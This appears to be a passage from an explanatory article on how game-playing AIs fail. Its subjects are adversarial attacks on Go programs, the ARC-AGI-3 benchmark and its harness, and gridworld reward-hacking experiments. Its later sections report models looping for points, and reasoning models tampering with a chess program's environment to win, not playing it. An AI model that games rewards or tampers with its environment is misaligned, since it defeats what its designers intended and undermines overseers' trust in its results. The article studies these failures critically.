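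A reader of *Beyond the Board*, the team's forum post about these experiments, had also suspected that convolutional networks were the cause, but dropped the idea after seeing this result. Both kinds of program learned by self-play, which Tseng and colleagues consider a likely remaining cause. They don't rule out a more general problem with neural networks, and they did not train a comparable program without self-play.

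Adversarial training may work better in other games, or with a wider range of attacks. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining against the paper's attackers made agents in several two-player games much more resilient, even to later attacks from other algorithms. The strictest test is to train new attackers after the defence is finished, as Tseng and colleagues did.

Their own nine-round defence was limited because finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A search that needs less computing might help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for game situations where agents fail without training an attacker. It keeps a varied collection of failures instead of only the worst one, and the Go defences seem to have lacked that variety. Tseng and colleagues also suggest training against a population of different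 agents, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack.

### Does a weakness matter if someone had to search for it?

One objection is that these attackers are artificial, since they played huge numbers of games against a frozen program to find a flaw, and Go is so complex that every program must have some. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Random opponents also failed in sumo, which suggests that self-play agents can cope with a good deal of strange behavior.

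The Melee agent is a counterexample because nobody trained an attacker against it. A player found its weakness at or around a tournament, using a tactic that needs almost no skill. The player may well have been trying odd things on purpose, but people often do that when playing against a machine.

The rarity of a failure is also less reassuring in a game with an opponent than in a maze, because an opponent who learns of a weakness can try to exploit it in every game, while a maze generator produces bad layouts at the same rate even after the weakness is known. Suppose a program wins 99 per cent of its ordinary games and 3 per cent of those against people who know the trick. It wins 98.9 per cent overall if one opponent in a thousand knows the trick, but only 51 per cent if half of them do.

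The weakness that the cyclic attack exploits is not confined to one network. Other players have used the attack by hand to beat several leading Go programs, including some that the researchers' attacker never trained against. Without further training, that attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program.

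A commenter in the forum discussion *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo has one or two errors that more training could fix, or an endless supply of them. The experiments so far don't clearly support either possibility. Most of the attackers that worked reliably used some form of cyclic group, which suggests one main weakness, but that weakness remained after every attempt to train it away. The gift attack shows there is at least one other weakness.

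The objection is more convincing when nobody is trying to beat the program. Researchers still use KataGo to measure positions. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), for example, uses KataGo's predictions of who will control each point to calculate how tense a position is. The overall pattern barely changed when KataGo searched ten times as much. This check can't detect errors that persist however long KataGo searches, as some of its misjudgements of cyclic groups do. But if those groups are as rare in ordinary games as Wu suggests, they should have little effect on averages over many positions.

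## Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

KataGo, the Melee agent and the Atari agents each learned one game by playing it many times. A language model usually has not practiced the game it is given. Its developers train it to predict text (pretraining) and then use reinforcement learning on many tasks, often in mathematics and programming. To play, it receives the game as text or pictures and responds with a move.

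The model's weights stay fixed during play, as the Atari agents' weights did in tests. The model can still learn about the game, because each request for a move can include a record of earlier moves and the model's own notes. The harness, which is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back, determines how much of that record it keeps. A failure can therefore come from the model, the harness or both.

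It is also harder to know which game states a language model has not seen. Witty and colleagues could be sure that their Amidar agent had never encountered the edited boards. A language model's training data may include guides to a game or similar puzzles, and outsiders can't check.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of AI systems, built 135 small games to reduce this problem and kept 110 of them private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't matter. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win a level, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

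Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can solve each one.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a fairly efficient human finisher took $h$ actions on a level and the agent took $a$, the agent's score for that level is

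$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. An agent that finished only the first level of about one game in 13, at human speed, would get the same score. In a preview competition the year before, a small network that learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen had scored 12.58 per cent. That competition used only three hidden games, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but systematic trial and error clearly helped.

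### Wrong theories of the rules

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 (which scored 0.43 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18 per cent) to find out why the scores were so low. ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' written reasoning with that strategy, and had a person check the findings.

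The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and pour paint from it to copy a target picture. By its sixth step, Opus had noted that one key turned the container and another poured the paint. It never worked out that it should use the two together to copy the picture, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Sokoban, Pong and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted actions testing rules that did not apply. The Atari agents often failed when a familiar game changed slightly, whereas these models applied knowledge of familiar games to new ones that only looked similar.

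In another game, Opus won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. The first level was consistent with both the true rule and the false one, much as every CoinRun training level was consistent with both "get the coin" and "go right". But Opus was still trying to win and was wrong only about how to do it, so this was a capability failure, even though the repeated clicking looked purposeful.

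This evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not determine its moves, and because GPT-5.5's explanations came from a separate test mode designed to draw them out, not from the scored games.

### How much of the failure was the harness?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the confusion to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen contains 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record had room for about 42 screens. A model could work out a rule, lose the reasoning behind it one step later, and eventually lose the evidence too.

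OpenAI changed both settings for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, so that the harness retained the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on those games. The settings are a convincing explanation for the difference because the comparison uses one model on the same games, although OpenAI has an interest in a high score.

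According to the technology news site The Decoder, the foundation defended its harness by saying that a standard setup without any provider's special settings makes comparisons between models fair. The two sides were partly answering different questions. A company that wants to know what its product can do should test the model with its usual memory, while a researcher comparing models needs to use the same harness for all of them.

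From September, the foundation reported both. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. These are the best scores at several dates on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
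| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The last two rows show the same model with two kinds of memory, so the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent is not progress over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. The Astra score comparable with Sol's is 62.7 per cent.

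Even the Standard scores are not perfectly comparable. When the foundation announced a score of 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, it also introduced a new prompt that explicitly invites models to write notes for later turns. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost. Some of them might have scored higher with the new prompt. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) adds that the foundation tested that model at only one level of reasoning effort, for lack of time. Neither seems enough to explain a rise from less than 1 per cent to more than 60.

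ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, unlike the earlier model, wrote compact notes in its own notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which steps remained in a plan. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, so it didn't win by trying everything.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from later in the year, including 97.46 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November. It doesn't identify the harness used. Its 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores probably don't belong in the Standard series. Smaller models still fail. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent on these games, although it scored 89 per cent on the foundation's first test, a set of static puzzles.

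The scores don't measure how unfamiliar the games were to the newest models. The private games were hidden, but a developer could generate thousands of similar ones and train on those. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the foundation's two earlier tests, whether or not anyone intended it. When Google's Gemini 3 reasoned about a puzzle from one of those tests, it used the test's code for colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The Decoder reports that the foundation attributed Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. Better reasoning and training on similar games could each explain part of that lead.

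### Going in circles in Pokémon

Long games make memory problems easier to see. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game that takes a person many hours, using a harness that supplied information from the game's memory and helped it find routes. According to Google's technical report on the model, once the record of play grew well past 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

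In that loop, Gemini had a long record of its visits and copied from it, unlike agents caught in the two-cell maze trap, which have no memory. Deleting old material from the record doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may then return to places it has already searched.

An agent can also get stuck because of mistakes in its notes. The same report describes false statements about the game entering Gemini's summaries and goals, after which it could spend a long time attempting something impossible. It repeatedly looked for Tea, an item that players need in the later remake but that does not exist in the original game. The model introduced this false belief, probably from text about the remake, and the harness kept presenting it as an established fact.

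Finishing a game shows that the model and harness together could play it, but not how much each contributed. For example, a harness that finds routes does a task on which the model might otherwise get stuck repeating the same actions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a harness that supplied only images of the screen. That is better evidence of the model's own ability, but the company gives only the outcome, not how often the agent got stuck.

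Pokémon is a familiar game for a model trained on internet text. OpenAI also cites a run in which Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Sol could not have won with memorised solutions alone, though knowledge of the first Slay the Spire may have helped.

Tools can change the result even more than memory. Strands Agents, a maker of software for AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 solved every level of ARC-AGI-3 when it could search a log of the game and write and run its own programs. Without these tools, the same model scored 30.16 per cent in the foundation's test. But such software doesn't always help in new games. In an earlier test, a harness that researchers had developed on three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent in a version of one game but left it at zero in another.

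### A boat race on a grid

Specification gaming, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designers wanted, is different from failing to learn the rules. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) looked for specification gaming by turning nine small games into text. DeepMind researchers had designed the games in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement-learning agents. Five of the games track both an observed reward, which the agent can earn, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

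One game is a simplified version of the CoastRunners problem. A boat moves round a small track and earns points for entering arrow-marked squares in the right direction. The hidden reward measures progress round the track. An agent can collect the same points repeatedly by stepping back from an arrow-marked square and entering it again.

Çağatan and Zhao gave four models the grid and a list of possible moves, but did not explain the goal or the reward. Each model saw its last four steps and played for at most 50 steps. The table shows average rewards over 100 games.

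| Model | Hidden reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.00 | −18.98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.66 | 9.43 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.06 | −19.94 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.42 | 24.07 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. In a game that Çağatan and Zhao show in detail, GPT-5-mini got stuck after step 36, moving back and forth across one arrow. It noted the oscillation in its written reasoning but carried on. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, but GPT-5-mini earned less than half the observed reward of the model that raced properly. Its behaviour is more like the circuit in Flower, which lowered the score, than the boat in the lagoon.

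Çağatan and Zhao also tested whether the missing instructions explained the low hidden reward. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. They emphasise that it still did worse than the Thinking model, which had received no such instruction. But the added sentence closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so the vague prompt mattered a good deal. The Instruct model's observed reward had also been very low without the instruction, which suggests that it was playing badly rather than exploiting the score.

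Clearer specification gaming appeared after training. Çağatan and Zhao took smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and trained them on the games with a method called GRPO. It plays a group of games from the same start, here four at a time, and compares each game's return $R_i$ with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

As in PPO, moves with a positive advantage, here $A_i$, become more likely. Suppose an agent earns 22 points by looping in each of three games and 6 by wandering in a fourth. Each looping game gets an advantage of about 0.58 and the wandering game gets −1.73, so looping becomes more common. Once the agent loops in all four games, their returns are equal, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

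The trained models learned to loop. The two largest ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Before training, the same models had scored low on both measures, so the training produced the gap between the two rewards.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. In their view, laps would have earned more, but the models settled on the loop before trying them. The scores suggest another explanation, because the model that completed laps earned an observed reward of only 24.07. Suppose an agent earns 3 points for entering an arrow square and loses 1 point per step, and a lap takes eight steps over four arrows. A lap then earns 4 points in eight steps, and a loop earns 1 point in two. Both average half a point per step, or about 25 points in a 50-step game, which is close to what the models earned. If laps and loops earn nearly the same reward, more exploration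 would not help much, and the designers would have to change the reward, as in CoastRunners.

### A supervisor, a switch and an early death

In another game, a short route crosses a square that carries a penalty. The penalty always lowers the hidden reward, but it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. Without any training on the game, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points of observed reward and 13.39 points of hidden reward. All four untrained models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was present, and they had not been told about the penalty, so they were not exploiting the supervisor's absence.

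Training raised the largest model's observed reward to about 40 and its hidden reward to about 25, but the gap remained. Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies on smaller models. Scoring individual steps instead of whole games made no difference, and neither did showing the model ten past steps instead of two. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut. A small reward for randomness had no effect, and a large one produced incoherent text.

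An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In one game, a square may shut the agent down, and the agent loses hidden reward if it gets around the shutdown. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, which appears excellent, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an item to collect and walked straight into it.

In a fourth game, the agent must reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. Most of the trained models learned to head for the water. Both the water and the goal end the game, and Çağatan and Zhao think the models confused the two. Dying early also avoids the penalty of one point per step. This makes entering the water a local optimum, like punching monkeys in Kangaroo, because it earns more than wandering until time runs out but far less than reaching the goal. One run of the largest model did learn to reach the goal and scored about 45.

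Training helped the smaller models in a game where the position of the lava changes. They learned to cross safely and did nearly as well on test games as in training. Untrained GPT-5-mini averaged −34 points, partly because it misjudged whether it stood in line with a gap. The observed and hidden rewards are the same in this game, so an agent can't raise one while lowering the other.

### Tampering with a chess game

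The gridworld agents could only choose moves within the game. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) gave language models access to the computer running a chess game and told them to beat a very strong chess program. Some models that reason at length before acting often tampered with the game instead of trying to win by normal play. Older models generally did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

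The prompt may have invited this behavior. The task was to win rather than to play fairly, the opponent was nearly unbeatable, and the means of tampering were within reach. A model could treat this as a computing puzzle in which any method counts. But most people asked to beat a chess program would understand that they have to play chess, and the reasoning models did not need a hint to cheat. The experiment shows that these models would cheat under pressure when nobody had ruled it out, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do after a clear instruction to make only legal moves.

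The language models' tampering at chess is also a looser kind of specification gaming than the boat's circling in CoastRunners. The boat agent's reward had trained it to circle. The language models had received no reward for tampering with that chess game, only an instruction, which they followed literally but not as intended. Earlier training may have rewarded similar shortcuts on programming tasks, but the chess results alone can't show that.

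Newer tests are designed to include less artificial shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models ordinary multi-step tasks involving tools, where a model could, for example, skip a check or alter the program that evaluates its work.

GPT-6 Astra had a similar opportunity in ARC-AGI-3. In one setup, it could run its own code in a sandbox, where it wrote map readers, route planners and simulations of the games. ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to escape the sandbox. However, Astra could win those games by playing them, while the chess models faced an opponent they had almost no chance of beating.
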